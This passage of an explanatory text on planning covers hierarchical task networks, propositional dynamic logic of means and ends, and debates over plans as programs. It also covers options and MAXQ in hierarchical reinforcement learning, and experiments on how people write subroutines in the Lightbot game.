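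Hierarchical methods can impose some rules that a STRIPS problem can't, partly because they can be recursive, with an action appearing among its own subtasks. Suppose "explore" has two methods. One is to do nothing, and the other is to open a gate, explore, and close a gate. Every plan these methods produce closes as many gates as it opens, however many that is. A STRIPS problem can't impose this rule because its fixed list of facts can represent counts only up to some limit.

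Even with recursive methods, the problem is decidable if every method puts its subtasks in a fixed order, because the agent then finishes each subtask before it starts the next. A program can make a table that shows, for each high-level action, which states it can lead to from each starting state. It fills in the primitive actions first, works up through the methods, and stops when it can add nothing more, which must happen because the table is finite. The table's size grows exponentially with the number of facts. Ten facts give 1,024 states, so the table needs about a million entries for each action.

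The table no longer works if the planner may interleave two recursive actions, as it did when it put the address in the middle of the journey. Suppose each action spells out a word one letter at a time, using its methods as the rules of a grammar. Preconditions force the second action to repeat each letter as soon as the first has produced it, so the planner can complete both actions only if the two grammars share a word. No program can determine, for every pair of grammars that methods can express, whether such a word exists.

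If the methods contain no recursion, there are only finitely many decompositions, so the problem is decidable even with interleaving. If the network contains only primitive actions and the planner just has to order them, the problem is NP-complete. Under other restrictions, it is decidable but needs *doubly exponential* memory, which grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

A formalism meant to reduce search can be this hard because any reduction comes from the particular methods somebody writes, not from the formalism itself. Methods specify which sequences of actions count as solutions, and a person can use them to describe a sensible way of catching a train or an unsolvable problem about grammars. One can even write a pair of methods for "reach the goal" that contain no advice. The first applies if the goal is already true, and does nothing. The second applies otherwise, and consists of performing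 any possible action and then "reach the goal" again. A planner with only these methods has to search as much as it would in the original STRIPS problem.

### Good plans that the methods leave out

Methods reduce search by leaving out options, some of which may be valuable. Suppose a colleague offers the traveller a free lift to the venue. The lift is quicker and cheaper than the train, and a STRIPS planner would find it if it had a description of the action. The HTN planner above won't, because its only methods for getting to the meeting are the train and the plane. By de Silva's definition, the lift isn't even a solution, since no decomposition of the task produces it.

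Designers can leave plans out deliberately. A company may want its employees to book through its own website, for example, and de Silva points out that an agent planning with HTN methods will follow the operational guidelines written into them. A planner free to combine primitive actions in any way might produce a plan that saves money by boarding without a ticket, if nobody had encoded the rule against it.

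When the omission is an accident, the designer can add a method for lifts, but only after thinking of lifts. Adding general methods for "reach the goal" would allow every possible plan, but would also require the full search. A sensible compromise is to try the stored methods first and search more widely only if they fail or if their best plan isn't good enough. The wider search will seldom be worth the effort for a traveller with a dull but reliable train, but a traveller whose methods all lead to a closed station can't get to the meeting without it.

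## In what sense is a plan a program?

Like computer programs, the methods of an HTN planner divide tasks into subtasks, test conditions and sometimes call themselves recursively. Psychologists had compared plans to programs before anyone built such a planner. Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960), in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, define a Plan as any hierarchical process in an organism that can control the order of a series of operations. In their view, a Plan is essentially to an organism what a program is to a computer.

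They wanted plans to fill a gap in the psychology of their time between what an animal knows and what it does. The book's first chapter, *Images and Plans*, discusses Edward Tolman, who explained the behaviour of rats by supposing that they have something like a mental map of their surroundings. His critic Edwin Guthrie complained that this leaves the rat "buried in thought", because a map shows where the food is but doesn't make the rat go there.

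### Test, operate, test, exit

Miller and his co-authors built plans out of a small unit called *test-operate-test-exit*, or TOTE. The organism tests whether things are as they should be. If they aren't, it acts to correct them and tests again, and it exits once the test succeeds.

Their best-known example is hammering a nail. The test is whether the nail still sticks up, and the operation is to hammer it. Hammering consists of two smaller units of the same kind, one for raising the hammer and one for bringing it down:

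```
While the nail sticks up:
    Raise the hammer until it is up
    Bring the hammer down until it hits the nail
```

The plan doesn't specify the number of blows, which depends on the nail and the wood. It is hierarchical because each operation can contain further units, and the same pattern could describe building a shed.

The unit fits some behaviour better than others. *A biopsychosocial model based on negative feedback and control* objects that the unit breaks control into separate stages, whereas someone steering a car adjusts the wheel continuously. William Powers's theory of perception and control has eleven levels, with program-like sequences on the ninth and adjustments such as steering on lower ones. On that view, a driver might follow a program to choose turnings but not to stay in the lane.

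### A logic of programs

Computer scientists use *propositional dynamic logic* to reason exactly about what programs bring about. Michael Fischer and Richard Ladner published it in 1979, building on work by Vaughan Pratt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Propositional Dynamic Logic* gives its rules.

The logic has two kinds of expression. A statement, such as "the nail sticks up", is true or false in a state. A program takes the world from one state to another. It may have several possible results, or none if nobody can carry it out in the present state. For a program *a* and a statement *p*:

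- [a]p means that p holds after *every* run of a.
- ⟨a⟩p means that p holds after *some* run of a.

There are four ways to build larger programs from smaller ones. The last column of the table shows how to work out what is true after every run of the larger program.

| Program | Meaning | p holds after every run if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| a ; b | Do a, then b | [a][b]p |
| a ∪ b | Do either a or b | [a]p and [b]p |
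| q? | Continue if q is true, otherwise fail | q → p (if q is true, so is p) |
| a* | Do a any finite number of times, or not at all | p and [a][a*]p |

(Hughes, Kroes and Zwart's list of axioms has "and" in place of "if" in the third row. This is a misprint, since their own worked example follows the version in the table.)

These pieces are enough for the usual instructions of a programming language. "If q, do a, otherwise do b" is (q? ; a) ∪ (not-q? ; b). "While q, do a" is (q? ; a)* ; not-q?, so the program for the nail becomes:

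(sticks up? ; hammer)* ; flush?

This program can't finish until the nail is flush with the surface, so the nail is flush after every run that finishes. The formula [a]p covers only those runs, so it is true even if the nail is being hammered into concrete, never moves, and no run finishes.

### Three kinds of means, exactly

Hughes and colleagues use dynamic logic, without repetition, to define the kinds of means that the example of the hut introduced informally. An action a is:

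- a *weakly sufficient* means to p if ⟨a⟩p
- a *strongly sufficient* means to p if [a]p and ⟨a⟩true
- a *necessary* means to p if p is attainable and every way of attaining it includes the steps of a in order, though other steps may come before, between or after them

The condition ⟨a⟩true requires that the agent can carry out a. Without it, an impossible action would be a sufficient means to every end, because the action has no runs and any claim about what holds after every run is trivially true.

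Their worked example is the start of a footrace. The race begins when the starter's pistol goes off. The starter can load the pistol if it isn't already loaded, and can pull the trigger. A loaded pistol may misfire, in which case nothing changes. The table shows how each action relates to the goal of starting the race, before the race has begun.

| Action | Pistol loaded | Pistol not loaded |
|---|---|---|
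| Load | Impossible | Necessary |
| Pull the trigger | Necessary and weakly sufficient | Necessary |
| Load, then pull the trigger | Impossible | Necessary and weakly sufficient |

If the pistol never misfired, both entries that read "weakly sufficient" would become "strongly sufficient".

A necessary means can fail even when the agent carries out every part of it. Suppose the starter can also unload the pistol. A starter who loads it, unloads it and pulls the trigger has performed both necessary steps in the right order, but the race hasn't begun. Hughes and colleagues therefore need to track the steps as well as the results to define necessity. They remark that flipping a light switch 32 times is a different action from doing nothing, even though it may leave everything as it was.

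The definition of strong sufficiency has a loophole. Hughes and colleagues say that the starter has no strongly sufficient means of starting the race, because the pistol may always misfire. But when the pistol is loaded, the program "pull the trigger ; race started?" meets the definition. If the pistol misfires, the test fails and the attempt doesn't count as a run. The race has therefore begun at the end of every run, and at least one run is possible, yet the starter still can't guarantee that the race will start. The program "pull the trigger until the race starts" meets the definition in the same way, although the pistol might misfire forever. A better definition would also require that the program can't get stuck or go on forever, however its actions turn out.

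Hughes and colleagues themselves point out a further problem, that of relevance. Pulling the trigger is strongly sufficient for 1 + 1 to equal 2, since that will be true whatever the starter does. They consider requiring that some other action might *not* bring about the end. But if it is nearly dawn and flipping a switch thirty times takes until sunrise, the thirty flips still count as a means of making the sun rise, because flipping it once doesn't take that long. They suspect that the comparison should be with actions that take equally long, but leave the question open.

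Means also depend on circumstances that a short statement leaves out. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a shortsighted suitor who reasons that his sweetheart might marry him if he had money, and that he could get money by robbing her. He concludes that if he robbed her, she might marry him. Hughes and colleagues block this conclusion by reading the first premise as a claim about what is *normally* true when he has money. Having money because he robbed her is not a normal case. The example shows why an agent can't always join two good means-end claims into a plan.

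### A short text for a very long run

A program can be far shorter than the series of actions it produces. This procedure solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs, where disc 1 is the smallest:

```
To move n discs from peg X to peg Y, using peg Z:
    If n is 0, do nothing. Otherwise:
    Move n − 1 discs from X to Z, using Y
    Move disc n from X to Y
    Move n − 1 discs from Z to Y, using X
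```

The procedure is *recursive*, meaning it calls itself on a smaller version of the same problem. It works for zero discs because there is nothing to move. If it works for n − 1 discs, it also works for n, because disc n is larger than all the others and they can rest on it as if its peg were empty. It therefore works for any number of discs.

With twenty discs, a list of the moves would fill about 21,000 pages at fifty moves a page, but the text of the procedure stays the same and only the value of n changes. The text is short because the run repeats the same pattern at different sizes. Bäckström and Jonsson's results on compact plans show that not every long plan has as much regularity to exploit.

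A player who follows the procedure has to keep track of up to twenty unfinished calls, which is hard to do without paper. The same moves come from a simple loop:

1. Move the smallest disc one peg round, always in the same direction.
2. Unless the puzzle is finished, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc, and go back to step 1.

The smallest disc first moves to the target peg if the number of discs is odd and to the spare peg if it is even. A player using the loop has to remember only the direction and whether the smallest disc moves next. So two different programs can produce the same actions, and one of them may be much easier for a particular agent to follow. The recursive version makes it easier to see why the moves work.

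### Programs with choices left in them

An ordinary program usually determines what to do next. A plan often doesn't, and programming languages for agents allow for this. Hector Levesque, Raymond Reiter and colleagues introduced one called Golog in 1997. It has tests, loops and procedures, like other languages, but the programmer can also leave a choice open. A Golog program for the trip might read, in plain English:

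```
Choose a train that arrives by 8:15
Buy a ticket for it
Take the bus to the station OR take a taxi to the station
Board the train, and get off in the city
If you do not have the address, look it up
Walk to the venue
```

The program comes with a description of what each primitive action requires and changes. Before the traveller acts, the interpreter (the software that runs the program) uses this description to search for choices that leave every later step possible. Like an HTN planner, it can therefore rule out a train the traveller cannot catch, and try a later one, before the traveller pays for a ticket.

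The amount of search depends on how much the programmer leaves open. A program with no choices requires no search. At the other extreme, "while you are not at the venue, do any possible action" contains no more advice than the HTN methods for "reach the goal" did. Most useful programs lie in between, with the parts that people already know how to do written out in full.

Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues (2016), in *Agent planning programs*, leave out even more. The instructions in such a program are goals rather than actions. Each one has a condition under which it is available, a goal to achieve, and something to keep true along the way. For a commuter, the program might have two instructions in an endless loop:

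- When at home, get to the office without running out of petrol.
- When at the office, get home without running out of petrol.

A planner can't work out how to carry out each instruction separately. Suppose the car has six litres of petrol and the motorway uses four litres each way. The motorway gets the commuter to the office but leaves too little petrol to get home. A slower road that passes a petrol station is therefore the right way to carry out the first instruction, even though that instruction alone gives no reason to prefer it. If several instructions are available next, the plan has to leave the agent able to carry out any of them, because someone else may choose which one.

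De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this problem is complete for exponential time, as is planning when the results of actions are uncertain but the agent can see the whole state.

### One plan for many problems

The Hanoi procedure is an example of a *generalized plan*, a plan that solves every problem in a family. Some of these plans are very simple. Suppose a robot has to walk from the left end of a corridor to the right end and back. It can see whether it is at an end, but not how long the corridor is. The next table gives it a complete set of instructions.

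| The robot is | It sees | It does | Afterwards it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going out | Anything but the right end | Steps right | Going out |
| Going out | The right end | Steps left | Coming back |
| Coming back | Anything but the left end | Steps left | Coming back |
| Coming back | The left end | Stops | Finished |

This is a *finite-state controller*, a program whose memory has a fixed number of settings. The robot needs memory because the middle of the corridor looks the same in both directions, so a rule that used only what the robot could currently see would send it the same way every time. With one item of memory, the controller works in a corridor of 5 cells, taking 8 steps, and in one of 5,000 cells, taking 9,998.

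In 2009 Blai Bonet, Héctor Palacios and Héctor Geffner showed how an ordinary planning program can find such controllers. They turned the search for a controller into a planning problem in which some of the planner's choices fill in rows of the table. The planner works on one or a few small examples, and the resulting controller often solves much larger ones.

But a controller that works on small examples may still fail on large ones. One that takes four steps right and four steps left also solves the corridor of five cells, but it fails in a corridor of six. A proof that a loop always works has to show that the loop keeps some condition true and makes progress. Dynamic logic has a rule for the first part. If every run of a that starts with p true also ends with p true, then p stays true however often the agent repeats a. In the corridor, each step keeps the robot between the two ends and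 brings it one cell closer to the end it is heading for, so it eventually gets there.

Progress also matters when one plan forms part of another. *Hierarchical inclusion* compares a plan inside a larger plan to a subroutine, and notes that the smaller plan must be guaranteed to end so that the larger one can continue. If the robot has to recharge next, a controller that paces the corridor forever would be useless as a first step.

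### Can the agent carry the program out?

A program can be correct and still be no use to the agent that has it. Suppose a safe has a two-digit code that the agent doesn't know. This program opens it:

```
If the code is 00, dial 00
If the code is 01, dial 01
...
If the code is 99, dial 99
```

Whatever the code is, exactly one of the hundred instructions applies, and carrying it out opens the safe. The program is strongly sufficient in Hughes and colleagues' sense. The agent can dial any number, but it can't tell which instruction applies.

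A program is *implementable* for an agent only if the agent can perform each primitive action and can know the result of each test when it reaches that test. Dynamic logic doesn't require this. Hughes and colleagues warn that the test "q?" stands only for q being true at that point, not for the act of checking whether q is true.

The agent could instead dial 00, then 01 if the safe is still shut, and so on. This program takes up to a hundred attempts, but it only tests whether the safe is open, which the agent can see. Or the agent could first read the code from a note in the desk, which would make the original program implementable. Finding something out can therefore be a necessary step in a plan even if it changes only what the agent knows.

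The agent doesn't have to know the results of its tests when it makes the plan. On Monday the traveller can plan to take the bus on Friday if it is running and a taxi otherwise, without knowing which it will be. The plan works as long as the traveller can see the bus, or a notice about the strike, on Friday morning. LaValle (2020) states this requirement generally in *A plan*. If an agent can't measure the state of the world, its plan has to select actions based on the information the agent has gathered so far.

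To carry out an instruction, an agent must also be able to identify the things the instruction mentions. "Board the train" is easy to follow if only one train is at the platform. If there are three, the traveller has to work out which one to board, and that may take more thought than the rest of the plan.

### Plans as maps and directions

Such difficulties led some researchers to reject the comparison with programs. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman distinguishes a model, which has the same structure as the thing it represents, from a map. The parts of a model of the DNA molecule correspond to the parts of the molecule. If a plan were a model of action, its steps would correspond to the steps of the action. Suchman thinks a plan is more like a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see it. The traveller still has to work out how the map relates to what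 is in front of them, and can't learn that from the map. Suchman concludes that saying people act according to plans only restates the question of how they manage to act sensibly.

Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, make a similar argument against the view they call *plan-as-program*. They associate it with a division of labour in which a clever planner writes the plan and a simple executive carries it out exactly. If anything unexpected happens, the executive stops and requests a new plan. Agre and Chapman compare this to "waiting for your car to hit something before bothering to change direction". The executive also misses opportunities, such as a pen lying on a desk when the plan is to fetch one from the kitchen.

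Agre and Chapman prefer to see plans as *communication*, and compare using a plan to following directions. Their main example is the walk of about three blocks from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway. The directions were to go left out of the door to the end of the street, cross Essex Street, go left up the hill and take the first right, after which the station would be on the left. Three people who didn't know the area all found the station this way.

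The directions left out a great deal. No sign near the crossing identified Essex Street. The directions didn't mention the fence that the walkers had to go round to reach the hill. The walkers also had to recognise that the car park before the first right turn wasn't a street. "The hill" was clear only because no other hill was visible from that corner. Agre and Chapman argue that all plans, including those people make for themselves, depend on an endless list of such shared understandings.

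The two researchers also recorded pairs of people playing cooperative video games. When one player told the other to turn left, the second player often did something else first. One went past the turning to collect an energy pod and then came back. If there was a monster behind a door on the right, a sensible player would turn right, kill it and only then turn left. Sometimes there was no left turn but an obvious right one, and the player might assume the speaker had said "left" but meant "right". In these cases, both players would usually agree that the instruction had been followed.

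Some organised activity needs no plan. Agre and Chapman wrote a program called Pengi that plays a video game in which a penguin kicks ice cubes at bees. In one situation, the penguin has to kick a cube so that it stops in line with a bee, then walk round the cube and kick it again. A planner would produce a four-step plan. Pengi may take the same four steps, but it chooses each one separately, based on how the cubes and bees are arranged at that moment, so it has no plan to repair if the bee moves.

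Pengi is good evidence that behaviour with a clear structure doesn't have to come from a plan with the same structure. It is weaker evidence about long tasks, because everything the penguin needs to know is on the screen, whereas a traveller at home can't see that the last ticket is about to sell out. Agre and Chapman accept that many activities need plans, and say that a harder version of the game might be one of them.

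Hughes and colleagues use programs throughout their analysis but concede that human actions are not much like programs. People have no fixed set of smallest actions from which they build the others. The alternatives they consider depend on the situation and their skill.

### Is knowing how like having a program?

A related dispute concerns what it is to know how to do something. Carlotta Pavese, in *Practical Senses* (2015), uses programs to explain this. A computer with a built-in operation for multiplying can use it directly, while a computer that has only addition built in needs a program that adds repeatedly. Pavese thinks that people who know how to do a task represent it in a similarly practical way, breaking it down into operations they can already perform.

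This works well for long division or the Tower of Hanoi, but less well for actions that don't break down into smaller steps. Someone who knows how to wiggle their ears has no smaller steps to follow. People who can't do it can have the same one-line program, "wiggle your ears", but they lack the ability it requires.

Riding a bicycle raises a similar problem. A rider constantly makes small corrections to stay upright. An engineer could write a program that makes these corrections, but a beginner who memorized its text would still fall off. Pavese can reply that the beginner doesn't have the program in the relevant sense, because they can't yet perform its operations. That is fair, but it means that most of what a cyclist knows is in the operations, not in the program that combines them. Her account is therefore better at explaining how people combine abilities than at explaining the abilities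 themselves.

### Leaving steps open

A program doesn't have to spell everything out, which is the natural defence of comparing plans to programs. Pollock's agents have schematic plans, so carrying one out takes further reasoning and isn't mechanical. But a schematic plan can still have the structure of a program if its steps are goals or high-level actions that the agent refines when it reaches them, as in PRS.

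*Execution-time Response* (Hammond, Agre and colleagues, 1990) includes further examples from two robotics researchers. In James Firby's system, a plan is a list of tasks rather than actions. Each task has a test for whether the robot has completed it and several methods for different circumstances. The robot picks a method when it gets to the task and tries again until the test succeeds, so it needs no separate procedure for failures. Such a task is very close to a TOTE unit with a choice of operations.

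Reid Simmons's robot plans only in as much detail as its current knowledge justifies. When it collects cups from the laboratory floor, it first looks for roughly cup-shaped regions in its camera image, then approaches each object and uses sonar to check whether it is a cup. A programmer could write "approach each possible cup and check it" in advance, but could not specify exactly where the robot should walk.

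In the same publication, Agre argues that leaving steps open brings back an ambiguity in the book by Miller and his co-authors. If an organism carries out a complete plan, the plan explains why its behaviour has the structure it does, but the organism will be inflexible. If it puts the plan together as it goes along, it can be flexible, but the plan no longer explains the structure. Agre doubts that the two accounts can explain both structure and flexibility at once.

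Both explanations can be right, as long as they apply to different levels. The traveller's plan explains why it books before it boards, and the events of Friday morning explain why it takes a taxi. The book's own first chapter describes plans in this way. Someone brushing their teeth decides to answer some letters after lunch, without thinking about whom to write to or where the stamps are. When the time comes, they work out the details from the name of the activity. The chapter says of our plans for the day that "rough, sketchy, flexible anticipations are usually sufficient", which is very different from the rigid executive that Agre and Chapman attack.

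The drawback of this defence is that it moves much of the intelligence from the program to whatever carries it out. "Get to the meeting" is a program with one step, and an agent that can carry it out without further instructions hardly needs the program. A program helps to explain what an agent does only to the extent that its tests, order or division into steps make a difference. The plan for the trip does help, because it matters that the ticket is bought first. The directions to the subway also help, even though the walker has to interpret every line.

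The player who hears "turn left" and turns right is a harder case. A program can leave open when the player turns and what else they do first, but it has to specify which courses of action count as carrying it out, and no reasonable program for turning left would count turning right instead. The player has understood what the speaker wanted and set the instruction aside, so Agre and Chapman's comparison of plans with communication fits this case better than the comparison with programs.

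## Where do higher-level actions come from?

People write the methods of an HTN planner and the procedures of a Golog program, but a commuter comes to treat "get to the station" as a single step, and a child learns to get dressed, without anyone writing out the steps. An agent that builds its own high-level actions has to learn how to carry each one out and solve the harder problem of working out which ones are worth having.

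### Options

Much of the research on this question belongs to *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the field its standard definition of a high-level action, which they call an *option*. It has three parts:

- An *initiation set*, which contains the states where the agent may start the option.
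- A *policy*, which gives the agent's actions while it follows the option.
- A *termination condition*, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

An option for opening a door, for example, can start in any state where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the door is open. A robot's option for docking with its battery charger might start only in states where the charger is in sight, so its policy doesn't have to be defined for other states.

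An option is more flexible than a stored sequence of actions because its policy can respond to what happens. If the robot's hand slips off the knob, the policy makes the robot reach for it again. A primitive action also counts as an option that always ends after one step, so an agent can choose between "take one step left" and "go to the next room" in the same way.

### Choosing between options of different lengths

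Options take different amounts of time, and an agent that discounts later rewards has to allow for this. With a discount factor γ, the value of a state s is:

V(s) = max over options of E[r + γᵏ V(s′)]

Here k is the number of steps the option lasts, r is the discounted reward the agent collects while it runs, and s′ is the state in which it ends. E is the average over random outcomes. If every option lasts one step, this becomes the usual equation for a Markov decision process.

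Chance can affect how long an option lasts as well as where it ends. If an option is equally likely to take four steps or six, the agent has to average γ⁴ and γ⁶, which differs slightly from using γ⁵.

The following grid has four rooms. The agent starts at S, and its goal is to reach G. It moves one cell at a time, and every move succeeds. A, B, C and G are doorways.

```
# # # # # # # # #
# S . . # . . . #
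# . . . A . . . #
# . . . # . . . #
# B # # # # # G #
# . . . # . . . #
# . . . C . . . #
# . . . # . . . #
# # # # # # # # #
```

Suppose reaching G gives a reward of 1, there are no other rewards, and γ is 0.9. Each room has two doorways, and for each one the agent has an option that takes it there by the shortest path.

| Option at S | Steps | Value of the doorway | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
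| Go to A | 4 | 0.9⁵ = 0.590 | 0.9⁴ × 0.590 = 0.387 |
| Go to B | 3 | 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 | 0.9³ × 0.349 = 0.254 |

The agent should go to A, although B is nearer, because A is only five steps from G and B is ten.

To find these values, the agent can give G the value 1 and every other cell 0, then apply the equation to all the cells repeatedly. If it considers only single moves, correct values spread outwards from G by one cell on each pass, so they take ten passes to reach B. With the doorway options, the first pass gives correct values to both rooms on the right, and the second gives them to all the remaining cells.

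Sutton and colleagues did this with a similar grid, in which a third of moves went in the wrong direction. Planning with doorway options again gave every cell an accurate value by the second pass. Each pass also took less computation, because the agent considered two doorway options in each state instead of four moves.

Their example was favourable, as they point out, because the goal was in a doorway. When they put the goal in the middle of a room, none of the doorway options ended at it, so the agent needed single moves as well. Accurate values then spread one cell at a time until they reached a doorway, and room by room after that. By the fourth pass, the values were close to correct everywhere.

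An agent can abandon an option before finishing it. Once it knows the values of its options, it can compare continuing with switching after each step. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent that switches whenever another option is worth more will do at least as well on average as one that always finishes. Rosie, the repair robot, had to be careful about reconsidering because deliberation took time, but this agent only compares values it has already worked out.

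### Learning each part separately

Sutton and colleagues wrote the doorway options themselves, including the policies. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) presents MAXQ, a method in which a programmer divides the task into subtasks but the agent learns the policy for each. The programmer also specifies when each subtask ends, which actions and smaller subtasks the agent may use in it, and how desirable each way of ending it is.

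Dietterich's main example is a taxi that has to collect a passenger and deliver them. Each action costs 1, and a delivery earns 20. Suppose the taxi is one cell south of the passenger. It has to move once, pick up the passenger, drive seven cells and put the passenger down. That is ten actions, so the value of its position is 20 − 10 = 10. MAXQ stores this value in pieces:

| Piece | Value |
|---|---|
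| Move one cell north | −1 |
| Then finish driving to the passenger | 0 |
| Then finish collecting the passenger | −1 |
| Then finish the whole job | 12 |
| Total | 10 |

The pieces are useful because the agent can learn some of them while ignoring most of the situation. The best route to a place doesn't depend on whether anyone is in the taxi, so the agent can learn it once and use it both to collect passengers and to deliver them.

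The drawback is that a good policy for each part may not add up to a good policy for the whole. Dietterich distinguishes two standards:

- A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the most reward of all the policies that fit the hierarchy.
- A *recursively optimal* policy is one in which each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it uses.

They differ in the grid above. Suppose the agent should reach G in as few moves as possible, and the programmer divides the trip from S into "leave the room" and "get to G from outside the room", treating both exits as equally good.

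| Policy | Leave the room | Get to G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursively optimal | 3 moves, through B | 10 moves | 13 moves |
| Hierarchically optimal | 4 moves, through A | 5 moves | 9 moves |

MAXQ would learn to leave through B because that is the best way out of the room, even though it makes the whole trip to G worse. The programmer could prevent this by adding a penalty of 5 for leaving through A and 10 for leaving through B, to account for the rest of the trip. The agent would then compare 4 + 5 for A with 3 + 10 for B and choose A. But to know those penalties, the programmer must already have solved the rest of the problem. Dietterich describes an earlier method that starts with guesses and corrects them by repeatedly solving the subtasks, but this is not always faster than solving the problem without a hierarchy.

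An advantage of recursive optimality is that the agent can reuse what it learns. Leaving by the nearest door takes the same moves wherever the goal is, whereas the best door for reaching G may be the wrong one for a different goal. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), which uses a similar example of a two-exit room, mentions a compromise. The designer can have only the subtasks where the destination matters take it into account. The agent then has more to learn for those subtasks but can still reuse the others everywhere.

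A hierarchically optimal policy may still not be the best possible policy, because the hierarchy may exclude the best one, as the traveller's methods excluded the free lift.

A badly defined subtask can keep an agent from ever reaching its goal. In a two-room maze, Dietterich considers a subtask for the second room that ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. This seems natural, since the subtask for the first room also ends when the robot leaves. But from most places in the second room, a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot learns to go back out. It then goes back and forth between the rooms forever, even though it carries out each subtask perfectly.

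### Which high-level actions are worth having?

MAXQ learns how to carry out subtasks, but Dietterich left the choice of subtasks to the programmer and hoped that later research would automate it. Researchers have since proposed several criteria that an agent could use to choose its own subtasks.

Many early proposals look for *bottlenecks*, which are states that an agent often has to pass through to reach other states. In the grid, these are the doorways. A program can find them on a map by looking for narrow links between well-connected regions. It can also find them from experience. In 2001 Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto proposed looking for states that an agent visits often when it succeeds but not when it fails. This avoids picking out the door of a cupboard that the agent never needs to open, which using the map alone would do.

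The Tower of Hanoi has bottlenecks too. With three discs, the 27 positions fall into three groups of nine, according to which peg the largest disc is on. Only one move connects each pair of groups, and the player can make it only when the two smaller discs are together on the remaining peg. A program that looked for narrow links between groups of positions would therefore find the subgoal that GPS reached by reasoning about differences, without anyone telling the program that the largest disc matters most.

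Another approach is to choose the high-level actions that save the most *planning*. The shortest route from S to G takes nine moves. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 sequences of that length. If the agent can also use the two doorway options, it has six choices at each step but needs only two steps, "go to A" and "go to G". That leaves 6² = 36 sequences to consider.

But every added option also gives the agent more to consider. If it adds twenty useless options instead, it still needs nine steps but has 24⁹ possible sequences, about ten million times as many as before. Sutton and colleagues warn that options can slow planning down for this reason. An agent also has to know roughly what tasks it will face to apply the criterion, because the doorway options would help little if every goal were in the room where it started.

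An agent can also favour high-level actions that it can *reuse*, or those that best *compress* its behaviour, meaning they give the shortest description of what it does. These two criteria often favour the same actions, since a procedure that the agent uses five times has to be written down only once. In the grid, all four criteria favour actions like "go to the doorway", so the grid is a poor test of which criterion is right.

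*Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* (Sanborn, Bourgin et al., 2018) uses a puzzle that is a better test, because the shortest program doesn't produce the shortest solution. The shortest solution has 46 actions, and a program that produces it needs at least 29 instructions. Another program solves the puzzle with 22 instructions but produces 87 actions. An agent that wants the shortest description should choose the second program, although it takes almost twice as many actions.

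### People who write their own subroutines

Sanborn and colleagues gave people this puzzle and five others in Lightbot, a game designed to teach children programming. The player writes a program for a robot that has to switch on all the blue tiles in a small world of blocks. The five basic instructions are walk, jump, turn left, turn right and switch on a light. The player may also be able to define *subroutines*, sequences of instructions that the program can run repeatedly with a single instruction each time.

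The experiment had 164 participants, none of whom reported any programming experience. Some could write only a plain list of actions, while others could also define four subroutines. In each group, the researchers paid some people more for shorter solutions and paid the others a fixed bonus for each puzzle.

The people without subroutines were good at finding short routes. Even with no reward for brevity, 55% of their solutions were as short as the best the researchers knew. The people with subroutines, even those who received a fixed bonus, wrote shorter programs, but their robots took more actions. They seem to have accepted a longer route in return for a simpler description, though the researchers had designed most of the puzzles to force a choice between the two.

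Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, used the same game to find out which descriptions people prefer. They analysed the 171 of 193 finishers who had taken no more than three college programming courses. All participants were in the same condition, in which they had ten tasks, could define subroutines, and earned more for shorter programs, up to $0.40 a task.

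In one task, the robot has to walk three cells and switch on a light, three times, with turns in between. Listing every action takes 18 instructions. The most common program put "walk, walk, walk, switch on the light" into a subroutine and used it three times, which reduced the total to 13 instructions. A rarer program was just as short and produced fewer actions, but used its subroutine only twice. Neither a preference for short programs nor a preference for few actions can explain why more people wrote the first one. In another task, the most common program was longer than a rarer one that produced the same actions, even though people lost money by writing the longer one.

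Correa and colleagues explain this by a preference for reuse. In their model, each use of a subroutine makes the next use of it more likely. Suppose a program has used subroutines n times so far, and nₖ of those uses were of subroutine k. When it next uses a subroutine, the probabilities are:

- for subroutine k: nₖ ÷ (n + α)
- for a new subroutine: α ÷ (n + α)

The number α controls how readily people create new subroutines. If α is 1, the probability of using one subroutine four times in a row is 1 × ½ × ⅔ × ¾ = ¼. The probability of using one subroutine twice and then another twice is one-sixth as high, at 1 × ½ × ⅓ × ¼ = 1/24.

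The preference for reusing subroutines goes beyond what the shortest description predicts. Each use of a subroutine adds one instruction to a program's length, whether it is the first use or the tenth, so reuse matters on that measure only if it makes the program shorter. In the model of Correa and colleagues, a program that relies on one familiar subroutine is more likely than a program of the same length that uses two.

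The next table compares how well different assumed preferences predicted the programs. The scores use the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra adjustable parameters. Lower scores are better.

| Assumed preference | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 43,419 |
| Short programs | 33,582 |
| Few actions | 31,769 |
| Short programs and few actions | 30,549 |
| Reuse | 26,987 |
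| Reuse and few actions | 25,680 |

(The reuse model also favours short programs, since each extra instruction lowers a program's probability.)

Models with a preference for reuse gave the best predictions on all ten tasks. A preference for few actions also predicted the programs better than a preference for short programs. This is surprising given the earlier study, and it suggests that people do care how far the robot has to walk.

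The main reason for caution is that Correa and colleagues tidied the programs before comparing them with the models. They changed 52%, for example by removing instructions that had no effect. In 13% of the programs, they put in a subroutine wherever it would fit, which increases reuse. But they report similar results when they control for this, and it is hard to explain in any other way why people wrote the programs that lost them money.

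It is less clear why people have this preference. One explanation Correa and colleagues suggest is that it limits search. Like an option, a subroutine saves steps but adds a choice, and someone who tries familiar subroutines first has fewer choices to consider. Consistent with this, people who wrote the common programs finished sooner and needed fewer test runs.

### Subgoals that save thinking

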